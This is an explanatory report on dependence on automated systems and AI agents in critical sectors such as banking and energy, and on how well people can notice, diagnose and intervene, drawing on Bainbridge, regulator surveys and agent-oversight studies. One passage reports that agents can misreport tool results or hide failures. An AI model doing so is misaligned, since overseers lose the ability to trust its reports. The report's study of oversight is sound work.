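# Dependence on Automated Systems in Critical Sectors and the Human Ability to Intervene

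## What does it mean to depend on an automated system?

Critical sectors are the parts of an economy and a state whose failure quickly harms many people. The main examples are finance, energy, defence and government. All of them run on automated systems, meaning software and machinery that gather information, make decisions or take actions without a person carrying out each step. Some of these systems follow rules that an engineer wrote, such as a relay that opens a circuit when the current passes a limit. Others use machine learning, in which software learns how to sort or predict from many examples. The newest are AI agents, which carry out several steps towards a goal and can operate other software as they do so.

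The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function "formerly carried out by a human". This definition implies that a person used to do the job. In many services that person has left, and in some there never was one. No clerk, for example, ever checked every card payment in the second before it cleared. The amount of work a machine does therefore does not determine whether anyone could still do that work without it.

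### Delegation and dependence

Delegation means letting a system decide or do something that a person otherwise would. Dependence is how much worse a service would become if the system disappeared, given the available substitutes.

An airliner's crew can delegate most of the flying to the autopilot without depending on it much. In cruise, the autopilot holds height, heading and speed for hours. If it disconnects, pilots who have recently flown by hand and have been following the flight can take the controls and carry on, though with a heavier workload.

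A company can depend heavily on an automated system even if it has delegated very little to it. For example, a power company's planners might consult a model that forecasts the next day's electricity demand. The model does not switch anything on or off, and the planners are free to ignore it. But if the two people who built it have left and the staff who once made forecasts by hand have retired, planners buying reserve power on a cold January evening would have little information to guide them without the model.

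Both examples are simplified, and the first holds only while the crew stays in practice. If the pilots get rusty, dependence rises even though the aircraft and the division of labour are the same. Dependence is therefore a property of the whole service, including its fallback, which consists of the people, tools and procedures that keep the service running without the system. An organisation can become more dependent without buying any software, just by letting a team retire. Being told that a system "only advises" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the person taking the advice may have nothing else to go on.

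### Four functions, each automated to its own degree

The word "automated" is too coarse for cases like these. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a single rating can't describe the whole system. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

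| Function | Autopilot in cruise | Demand forecast | Bank's payment-fraud system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High | High | High |
| Analysing it | High | High | High |
| Choosing | High, within the course the crew set | Low; planners choose | High for clear cases, low for those that go to an analyst |
| Acting | High | None | High; the software holds or releases the payment |

The profile shows that the power company depends on software for information. Its planners make all the decisions and carry them out, but only the software can assemble the overview they work from.

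The scheme is less well supported as a prediction of how people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex industrial systems, agreed with the researcher Kaber that models of this kind, which are based on human information processing, may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They wanted research to move from constrained, artificial tasks towards real operating environments. The four functions are best used to describe what someone has automated.

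### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role. A human *in the loop* must approve each action before it happens. A human *on the loop* watches the system and can stop it. A human *out of the loop* can neither approve nor stop its actions, because the design leaves no time to step in or because they have lost track of what the system is doing. At a bank, an analyst who releases held payments one at a time is in the loop. A colleague who watches the totals on a screen and can suspend the blocking is on the loop. Everyone is out of the loop for a payment that clears overnight in under a second.

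People commonly rank these positions with "in the loop" at the top. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) keeps that order, with approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest control. It adds that approval decays into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, and that monitoring relies on vigilance, which also decays. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) draws on a taxonomy by Baum and Laux that nearly reverses this order. In their taxonomy, the person in the loop helps produce the output, since nothing comes out without them. The person on the loop stands outside and can correct the output, and Baum and Laux count only this role as oversight. This seems too strict, since an approver who sometimes refuses for good reasons is surely overseeing something, but their warning about routine approval is sound.

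A marketing disaster at Starbucks Korea in May 2026 shows that an approval process does not guarantee human review of AI output. According to press reports recounted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), seven people handled the promotion in a four-stage approval process, and some signed off without opening the attachments. Someone then added the offending slogan, which came from a generative AI tool, without submitting it for approval. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to judge independently.

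### The five steps of an intervention

Intervention takes more than having a person in position. It is the whole sequence of noticing a problem, diagnosing it, deciding what to do, acting, and restoring the service. For example, a bank might use software that scores every outgoing payment for fraud, holds the suspicious ones, and lets the rest through. If the scores went wrong, the bank would need to carry out each of these steps.

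How quickly a bank notices errors in its fraud-detection software depends on the kind of error. If the software holds too many legitimate payments, customers call within the hour. If it lets thefts through, no alert appears, and the bank learns of the error days later, when account holders read their statements.

*Diagnosing* can fail even when everyone has noticed a problem. A jump in held payments might reflect a real wave of fraud, a broken data feed, or a change in how people shop before a holiday. Each cause calls for a different response, and the worst mistake would be to loosen the filter during a real attack.

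*Deciding* fails when an analyst knows what is wrong but has no authority to suspend the filter, or when managers cannot agree on whether angry customers or stolen money would be worse.

Intervention fails when people cannot switch off one part of the system separately, or when their order to stop takes effect after the money has gone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly argues that a person who steps in only after an AI agent has made the consequential change has no meaningful control, whatever their official role.

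*Restoring* is the step planners most easily forget. Once the filter works again, someone must still release the legitimate payments in the queue, refund the victims and explain the delay to merchants. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) includes this problem among the ways agents' errors do damage, because returning a system to its earlier state does not undo the consequences outside it.

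Other accounts divide the sequence differently. Chin and colleagues use three functions (sensing, decision-making and intervention) and show that each can fail while the others work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a loop in which overseers monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene. The five-step version keeps restoration as a separate step, which matters in sectors where service must resume.

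German banks went through something like the full sequence in late August 2025. PaymentsJournal's *PayPal Disruption Leads to Fraud Surge at German Banks* summarised a report in the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that PayPal's scam filters had wholly or largely stopped working and that a surge of unchecked direct debits had reached the banks. The banks flagged millions of these debits as suspicious, and several, including DZ Bank and BayernLB, then stopped PayPal payments altogether. The Paypers' *German banks halt EUR 10 billion in PayPal transactions over fraud* (2025) cited the newspaper's total of more than €10 billion in halted payments, as well as a banking source who told Reuters that the sum was between hundreds of millions and billions.

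The banks noticed, decided and acted within days, but their action was blunt, because stopping everything is quicker than sorting the genuine debits from the rest. TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions* reported delayed payments for merchants and customers. PayPal acknowledged a disruption, since resolved, that had delayed transactions "for a small number of accounts", which is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's figures. The banks had also been depending on a filter that belonged to another company and that they could neither inspect nor repair.

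### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why a person might fail at these steps when they would once have managed them easily. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck, and about automation that leaves a human operator responsible for abnormal conditions.

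She starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to remove them. But the designer cannot automate everything, and leaves the operator the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator often has little support in doing them. Broadly, the operator must watch the automatic system and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

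Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new output level with very few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, making the process swing around the target. After watching a screen for long enough, an expert operates like a novice again. Worse, operators are likely to have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

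Intervening also requires knowledge. People easily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results. They do not retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Operators also need to know the present state of the plant. Manual operators kept a running set of predictions and half-made decisions in their heads, which took time to build up. Some came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic controller has no time to do this and must act on minimal information.

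Bainbridge thought that just watching the system would be no easier for the operator. Citing vigilance experiments by Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

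Bainbridge questions whether an operator can check a computer's decisions. The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions faster and better than the operator, using more variables. The operator cannot verify them as they happen and can only judge whether they look broadly acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule them. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". The most successful systems, which rarely need help, may therefore require the greatest spending on operator training.

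Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on other people's studies. Its claims that skill and attention fade are empirical, and researchers have since tested both. Bainbridge did not oppose automation. She cited work by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator.

She also set out conditions under which the problem shrinks. If shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the system should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. The problem is most serious for services that nobody can safely stop, where a person has enough time to be held responsible for a failure but not necessarily enough to fix it. She gives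 the example of an aircraft in flight, and a power grid also fits. A payment system fits only partly, since a bank can hold payments for a while, though at the merchants' expense.

### What changes with machine learning and agents

Bainbridge had in mind computers that follow rules. Much of the experimental evidence also comes from such systems, but most current concern is about newer ones, and the difference affects what a supervisor can do.

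Suppose the bank's filter holds any first payment above €5,000 to a new foreign account. An analyst who doubts a decision can read the rule afterwards and see why the software held the payment, even if there was no time to check when it happened. Chin and colleagues write that systems built on explicit knowledge are easier to interpret, and reliable within the domain that knowledge covers. Such systems can also cause harm. The same paper cites the Flash Crash of 2010, in which conventional trading algorithms reacted to one another in a rapid loop and briefly crashed the stock market.

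If a learned model replaces the rule, it might give the payment a score of 0.93. No written rule explains that score, and the model's performance can vary across cases in ways its builders did not foresee. Bainbridge's operator lacked the time to check the computer against its rules, and the supervisor of a learned model has neither the time nor the rules. The supervisor must therefore judge the model by its record over many cases or by independent evidence about this payment.

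An agent goes further and might look up the customer's history, write to the customer, read the reply, release the payment and close the case. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this is harder to supervise than a single prediction. Agents take many intermediate steps, faster than anyone can review them, and an early mistake carries through into later steps. Agents can also misreport what a tool returned or produce accounts that hide failures, so the record needs checking too. Users who must approve step after step stop reading what they approve. Theirs is a position paper, and they describe the evidence that Bainbridge's irony extends to agents as still emerging, though the mechanism is plausibly the same.

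Organisations have so far tended to keep agents under close human supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains, in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. This offers some reassurance, but an agent can move money or delete a database in fewer than ten steps. Close supervision also demands a lot of human attention, and an agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much. The paper also reports that two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 points needed 39.2% and 29.6% human review to reach the same reliability.

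### Losing control without an AI gaining it

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They focus on people's control, whereas public debate about "loss of control" usually concerns an AI system that escapes human constraint. Control depends on four things: the ability to set and revise goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to cope with whatever the environment brings (the cybernetician Ashby's "requisite variety"); and subsystems whose goals fit those of the larger system. If any of these fails, people lose some control, even if nothing else gains it.

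On this view, a bank that can no longer both stop thieves and pay merchants on time has lost control of its payment service, even if the cause is a broken filter that has no aims. Courts can lose control of their work when they lack the staff to verify large amounts of cheaply fabricated evidence. Many organisations can also lose control at the same time. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces, so a failure at one of them could affect a great many customers.

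The definition can be criticised as too wide, since even a broken thermostat counts as a loss of control. The paper accepts this and responds that one must always ask who has lost control, and at what level. For example, a delivery company that loses one lorry can send another, and a shepherd can move a flock without directing each sheep. For critical services, a wide definition is mostly an advantage, because people who rely on a payment system or a power supply care much more about whether it works than about how sophisticated the software that broke it was. However, the term "loss of control" alone conveys little about severity.

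The case of Klarna, a payments company, shows how delegation turns into dependence of this kind. In 2024 the company reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats. It said the assistant had dealt with 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for human staff. Klarna slowed its hiring and let its headcount shrink. Service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and its chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna had come to depend on the assistant, although the assistant had gained nothing, because the company mistook speed on easy questions for the capacity to handle all of them and reduced the staff who could take over. Chin and colleagues recommend introducing such systems in small, reversible steps, with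 a fallback plan for withdrawing them. Klarna could still recruit replacements, but the power company whose forecasters have retired may find nobody to hire.

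## How can delegation and dependence be measured?

In 2024 Klarna could count the chats its AI assistant handled and time the answers. Those numbers measured delegation, but not how badly service would suffer with fewer human agents to fall back on, or how many wrong answers people caught. To learn these things, an organisation needs several kinds of measure, because any one can mislead on its own: the share of decisions that nobody reviews, the permissions a system holds, how its supervisors behave, how often they catch planted errors, and the time and staff needed to carry on without the system.

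There is little public data on critical sectors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists as a research priority "critical overreliance", meaning dependence on AI for decisions such as how to run an energy grid. The Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, acknowledges in the paper that it lacks reliable data on how different sectors use such systems. Some of the best evidence comes instead from programmers and airport security staff.

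### Decisions that nobody reviews

Suppose a bank's software makes 10,000 payment decisions a day, of which 200 are wrong. Staff review 5% of the decisions and catch 60% of the errors they see. The other 95% take effect without human review. How much protection the review provides depends on which 5% the staff see.

| | Reviewers see a random 5% | Reviewers see a well-chosen 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 500 | 500 |
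| Errors among them | 10 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 6 | 60 |
| Share of all errors stopped | 3% | 30% |

The share of errors stopped is the share that reaches a reviewer multiplied by the share the reviewer catches, regardless of the total number of errors. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see, they stop 3% of all errors when random selection sends them 5% (0.05 × 0.6), and 30% when better selection sends them half (0.5 × 0.6). With random selection, even perfect reviewers would stop only 5%, so choosing better cases for reviewers helps much more than training them harder.

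It is hard to know whether the right cases are being chosen for review. Software usually picks them, and it may miss whole classes of error. The bank can find out only by also checking some of the 9,500 decisions that the software did not flag. In this example, those decisions contain 100 errors, about 1%. A hundred random checks a day would turn up roughly two errors every three days, so it could take weeks to notice that the flagging had got worse. The checks are also dull and expensive, which makes them an obvious thing to cut when budgets are tight.

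A plain count also treats all decisions as equal. If the 500 reviewed payments are the largest and carry 80% of the money, then 95% of decisions go unreviewed but only 20% of the money does. Weighting decisions by their consequences is better in principle. Payments can easily be weighted by amount, but there is no agreed unit for comparing a wrongly refused benefit with a wrongly disconnected substation.

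Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is a large-scale attempt at such weighting. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions that customers' agents took through other software, and had Claude judge each one. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These averages are only partly reassuring, because 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions, and the figure for human involvement is an upper bound, since Claude sometimes identified involvement where there was none. Human involvement was also lower on harder work, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

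Claude also scored each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A group of actions in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. That risk score may be too low if the trades were real, which Anthropic could not determine. Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions, with little meaning on their own. Any measure that weights actions by their consequences depends on the quality of judgements like these.

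### What the system is allowed to do

Permissions are a useful measure because an organisation can check them before anything goes wrong. Software that can only read account data may mislead its user but cannot move the money itself.

The UK AI Security Institute used this approach in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 to study the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Developers use it to publish "servers", small programs that give agents one or more tools, such as looking up a share price or sending a payment. The Institute collected 27,899 listings from the Smithery registry, Anthropic's official list and the code-sharing site GitHub. It then used a language model, with human review as a check, to classify over 1,000 of the public, finance-focused servers into five levels of autonomy based on their tools, their descriptions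 and what they let an agent do.

| Level | What the server allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading a trusted source | Stock data |
| 2 | Reading and analysing without restriction | Research for a report on a merger |
| 3 | Enabling execution | Managing authorisation |
| 4 | Execution within boundaries | Cryptocurrency transfers |
| 5 | Unrestricted execution | Operating a computer |

The Institute then tracked the servers that developers published each month from December 2024 to July 2025. Levels 4 and 5 increasingly dominated the new releases, with the sharpest increase between June and July. The Institute took this as an early sign that people were giving AI systems broader powers to act in finance.

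The count of newly published servers is evidence about what developers were building. The report calls this "usage data", but the count cannot establish that any agent used the servers, let alone with real money. The Institute did not check that the servers did what their publishers claimed, and a tool that a bank builds for its own staff would never appear in a public listing. The results also give a hobbyist's trading bot that nobody installed the same weight as a payment company's official server.

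Despite its name, the scale measures permissions. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a much larger follow-up from the same Institute, states that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone configures it, not on which tools it has. An agent that can transfer cryptocurrency but must ask before every transfer has a level 4 tool and very little autonomy.

Stein's study covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers, from all sectors, between November 2024 and February 2026. It sorts them into tools that read, tools that analyse and tools that act by changing something outside the agent. It also includes download figures for 3,854 of the servers. Tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the period, and the number of servers able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a shorter account of the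 same project, gives starting figures of 24% and 46, but the trend is the same. The Bank of England collaborated on the project and also surveys financial firms directly about their use of AI.

Downloads are a closer measure of use than listings, but a download shows only that someone installed a server. Stein warns that the data might mostly show what developers are trying out. The method also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so installing a server with nine tools that act and one that reads adds nine to the count for action and one to the count for reading, whichever tools the agent calls. Finance is also a small part of the total. Business management, finance and customer service together account for 18% of the tools, but servers mainly for that work received just 5% of downloads, while servers for software development and other IT work received 90%.

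Lists of permissions are becoming less informative as tools become more general. A tool that sends cryptocurrency has one obvious purpose, but one that controls a web browser can read the news, file a tax return or empty an account. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads in the same period, and Stein accepts that if this continues, researchers will learn less about particular sectors from tracking tools.

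The same problem arises inside a single organisation, as figures from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, illustrate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. While 5% had allowed every command outright, another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python, which looks narrower but in practice permits nearly the same actions. An auditor who searched the settings only for rules that explicitly allow every command would therefore miss most of the users who had given the agent such broad permission.

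### What the supervisors do

When people review a system's work, the software usually logs how long they take and how often they override the system, meaning that they reject or reverse what it proposed or did. Both figures are easy to collect, and managers tend to read too much into them.

Review time is more useful for detecting inadequate reviews than for confirming careful ones. A reviewer who approves a case in eight seconds when it takes three minutes to read has not reviewed it properly. But if a case stays open for ten minutes, the reviewer may have considered it carefully or may have been doing something else. At Starbucks Korea, some people approved a promotion without opening the attachments, so a record of opened files would have been more useful than a record of signatures.

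The override rate is even harder to interpret, because it depends on both the quality of the system and the attention of the reviewer. A reviewer who checks 10,000 decisions and correctly overrides 60 has an override rate of 0.6%. The system could have made 100 errors, of which the reviewer caught 60% and missed the other 40, or 600 errors, of which the reviewer caught 10% and missed the other 540. Wrongly rejecting good decisions would also raise the rate, making the reviewer look more vigilant while making the service worse.

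Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests for permission. Anthropic suspects that many of them click through by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of requests when the agent presents a whole plan for approval. The difference suggests reflexive approval but doesn't prove it, because most individual commands are probably harmless and a plan gives the user far more to disagree with.

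A falling rate of intervention can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes the drop in interventions encouraging, although here too Claude judged which tasks succeeded.

The most detailed public data on how supervision changes with experience come from Anthropic's autonomy study. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working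 until it stops.

These users were moving from approving each step (being "in the loop") to letting the agent run and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop"). Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, since they can refuse a step instead. Once they let the agent run, interrupting is the main way to correct it. Anthropic sees the increase in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring actively, which is plausible. It also acknowledges other explanations: experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more human input, and the default settings pushed beginners towards approving each step.

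Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching an error. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Counting both kinds of pause as human oversight would overstate how vigilant people were.

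These findings may not carry over well to critical sectors. Anthropic notes that programmers can run code to see whether it works, while checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. The approval rates from early 2026 are also becoming outdated, because many users have since changed how they review the agent's actions. In August 2026 the company began making automatic review by a second piece of software the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

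### Planted errors

A seeded-error test plants known errors among real cases and counts how many the reviewers catch. Knowing the right answers in advance makes it possible to distinguish reviewers who flag few errors because the system is good from those who are inattentive. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the test's basic principles to a suggestion about radar monitors and industrial inspectors that the psychologist Broadbent called common in 1964.

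Airports routinely use planted images to test whether screeners notice threats. In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the American aviation regulator was about to introduce threat image projection at security checkpoints. The software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the X-ray again without it. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag. The system records whether the screener caught each planted image.

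Regulations in several places now include threat image projection. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* describes it as a regulated provision for cabin baggage in the United Kingdom, which the company has supported for more than 20 years. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold.

Planting images of fictional bombs also changes the performance it measures, mostly for the better. Screeners rarely see real bombs, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Seeing fictional ones regularly keeps screeners in practice and gives them feedback they would not otherwise get on the job.

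Researchers were surprisingly slow to establish whether the scores mean much. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one, since some images are much easier than others and anyone can score well by luck. To answer this, they measured reliability, the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is the usual minimum for a first indication, and at least 0.8 is advisable where a score has consequences for the individual.

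About 100 images per screener were enough to reach a reliability of 0.7 if the average hit rate was below 90%. Reliability then grew with the number of images as a standard formula predicts. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Doubling a test from 100 images to 200 would therefore raise its reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82.

Over the four years, the average hit rate rose and the screeners became harder to tell apart because many were close to the maximum. By the last six months, it took 189 images to reach 0.7 and 324 to reach 0.8, and about 82% of screeners had not seen that many. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored images, and the data could not separate the two explanations. An organisation that plants the same errors year after year should therefore expect its results to improve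 even if its reviewers have not become more skilled.

The study also compared the scores with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. Those who detected more planted images also found more of the smuggled items. An increase of one standard deviation in the planted-image hit rate raised the odds of finding a real item by nearly half. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the smuggled items, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats. In an earlier study, screeners at one airport judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic.

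The airport's system offered no usable measure of false alarms, because its count of rejected bags included many that broke other rules, such as the limits on liquids. A screener who stopped every bag would have a perfect hit rate, as would a fraud analyst who held every payment. A bank that copied this test would therefore also need to count the legitimate payments its analysts held.

Anthropic ran a seeded-error test on the approval of agents' actions, in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, which fits Bainbridge's account of fading vigilance. This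 result is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate, because the testers should have refused this request.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the test to justify replacing manual approval with automatic review, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own data were at risk. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each person saw one planted command, so the test can measure the group's performance but cannot identify its careful members. The 13.6% figure should not be applied to bank analysts or grid operators, who have different training and alarms. Still, the gap between that figure and the airport's 79% suggests that people perform very differently when finding threats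 is their job than when it interrupts their job.

Even a well-run test with planted errors covers only the errors its designers thought of. It mostly measures whether people notice them, which is only the first step in intervening.

### Running without the system

The most direct way to measure dependence is to find out how long the service could last without the system and how much of the normal load the fallback could carry. Suppose the bank's 10,000 payment decisions arrive over ten hours, and its six analysts can each handle 40 an hour. If the software fails, they can handle 240 of the 1,000 decisions that arrive each hour, or 24%, and the rest queue. For the power company whose forecasters have retired, the figure would be close to zero.

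Hours of use are a poor substitute for this test. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The figure shows that they use it heavily, but not how well they could still program without it.

Outages can reveal dependence that usage figures don't show. The UK AI Security Institute studied posts in a Reddit community for users of Character.AI, which offers AI companions. The community normally produced about 33 posts an hour, but during one outage on 10 June the rate rose to more than 30 times the average. Across the outages, many people described anxiety, restlessness or disrupted sleep. This emotional dependence is very different from dependence in a control room, and the people who post during an outage are likely to be the most upset. But the posts showed how people reacted to losing the service, not how much they predicted they would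 miss it. The failure of PayPal's filters revealed the German banks' dependence just as clearly, but did far more harm.

A planned drill is a safer way to find out, though it tends to overstate how well the organisation would cope. Managers choose a quiet day, warn the staff and make sure the most experienced people are on shift. They may switch off the application but keep the data feed or cloud service running, even though a real failure would take that down too. The result is best treated as an upper limit on what the fallback can do, and it goes out of date as people leave. Speed alone is a bad test of capacity, since analysts can clear 40 payments an hour by approving them all. Planting a few false payments in the drill would show whether they were still checking.

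## How much do banks and markets leave to AI?

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets, regularly ask financial firms in Britain how they use AI and how much they let it decide. Their fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (October 2026), found that most of the firms that answered its detailed questions use AI agents, but hardly any let them act with little supervision. The firms also buy a growing share of their most important AI from other companies, and limiting what agents can do does not reduce that dependence.

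### Many agents, few of them free to act

DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports on a survey answered by 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. Of these, 105 completed the full version, which contained the questions about agents. These questions distinguished four levels of autonomy.

| Step | What the agent may do | Share of firms | Approximate number of firms |
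|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending | Support a decision that a person makes | 80% | 84 |
| Constrained execution | Act within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy | Act, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Broad autonomy | Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can have agents at several steps. The last figure represents about two firms, so two more positive answers would have doubled it. The regulators present the results as evidence only about the firms that took part. Firms that use a lot of AI may also have been more willing to complete a long questionnaire.

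The survey counts firms, so it gives little indication of the share of decisions that nobody reviews. A bank with one agent that sorts IT requests counts the same as a bank with a thousand agents. The third step is particularly hard to interpret, because how much an agent can do alone depends on which actions need approval. An agent that needs approval only for payments above £1 million could make nearly all of a retail bank's payments alone, and the bank could still describe its autonomy as conditional.

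Firms are much more cautious about the tasks that matter most. The most common agents help staff with office work and programming. About 16% of firms use agents to communicate automatically with customers, and 34% either do so or plan to within the next year. For sensitive tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers, the figure is no higher than 9%, even when firms' plans are included.

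JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, some of the largest firms, also do not allow AI to decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) found that human traders expect this to last, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have a stake in whether software replaces them, but the survey's 9% supports their view for at least the coming year.

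华尔街见闻's *英国央行官员称AI模型犹如会说谎的青少年，智能体兴起或引发市场崩盘* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, spoke about investors' use of AI at a conference in June 2026. She said they mainly used it for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that the use of agents able to carry out tasks alone could rise quickly.

### Two figures of 2% that measure different things

The regulators' previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also gives a figure of 2% for full autonomy. The two figures cannot be compared, so they do not show that nothing changed in two years.

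In 2024, 118 firms reported on their "use cases", meaning the jobs for which they used AI. Of these use cases, 55% involved some automated decision-making. The survey classed 24% of that group as semi-autonomous, able to make a range of decisions alone but designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. Fully autonomous decision-making accounted for 2% of all use cases, whereas the 2% figure for 2026 is a share of firms.

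A figure of 2% can describe very different amounts of automation, depending on whether it is a share of use cases or of firms. Suppose 100 firms have ten use cases each, or 1,000 in total. If 2% of the use cases are fully autonomous, there are 20 of them, which could be spread across 20 firms or belong to just two firms that automate everything. If instead 2% of firms have one fully autonomous use case each, there are only two, or 0.2% of all use cases.

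The surveys also covered different technology. The 2024 question was about AI of every kind, while the 2026 question was about agents. The most common kind of AI in the 2024 survey was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and made up 32% of reported use cases. Banks have long used models like this to score loans and payments. A bank could truthfully report that it has no agent with broad autonomy even if its fraud filter holds or releases thousands of customers' payments a day without review, because the filter is not an agent.

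The share of responding firms that use AI rose from 58% in the 2022 survey to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. Comparing these figures requires care because the regulators warn that the respondents and the scope of the questions also changed between surveys.

### Dependence on suppliers

The trend towards buying AI from outside suppliers is clearer. These suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Their share of the systems that firms rated as highly material rose from 35% to 53%. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) also gives the 53% figure.

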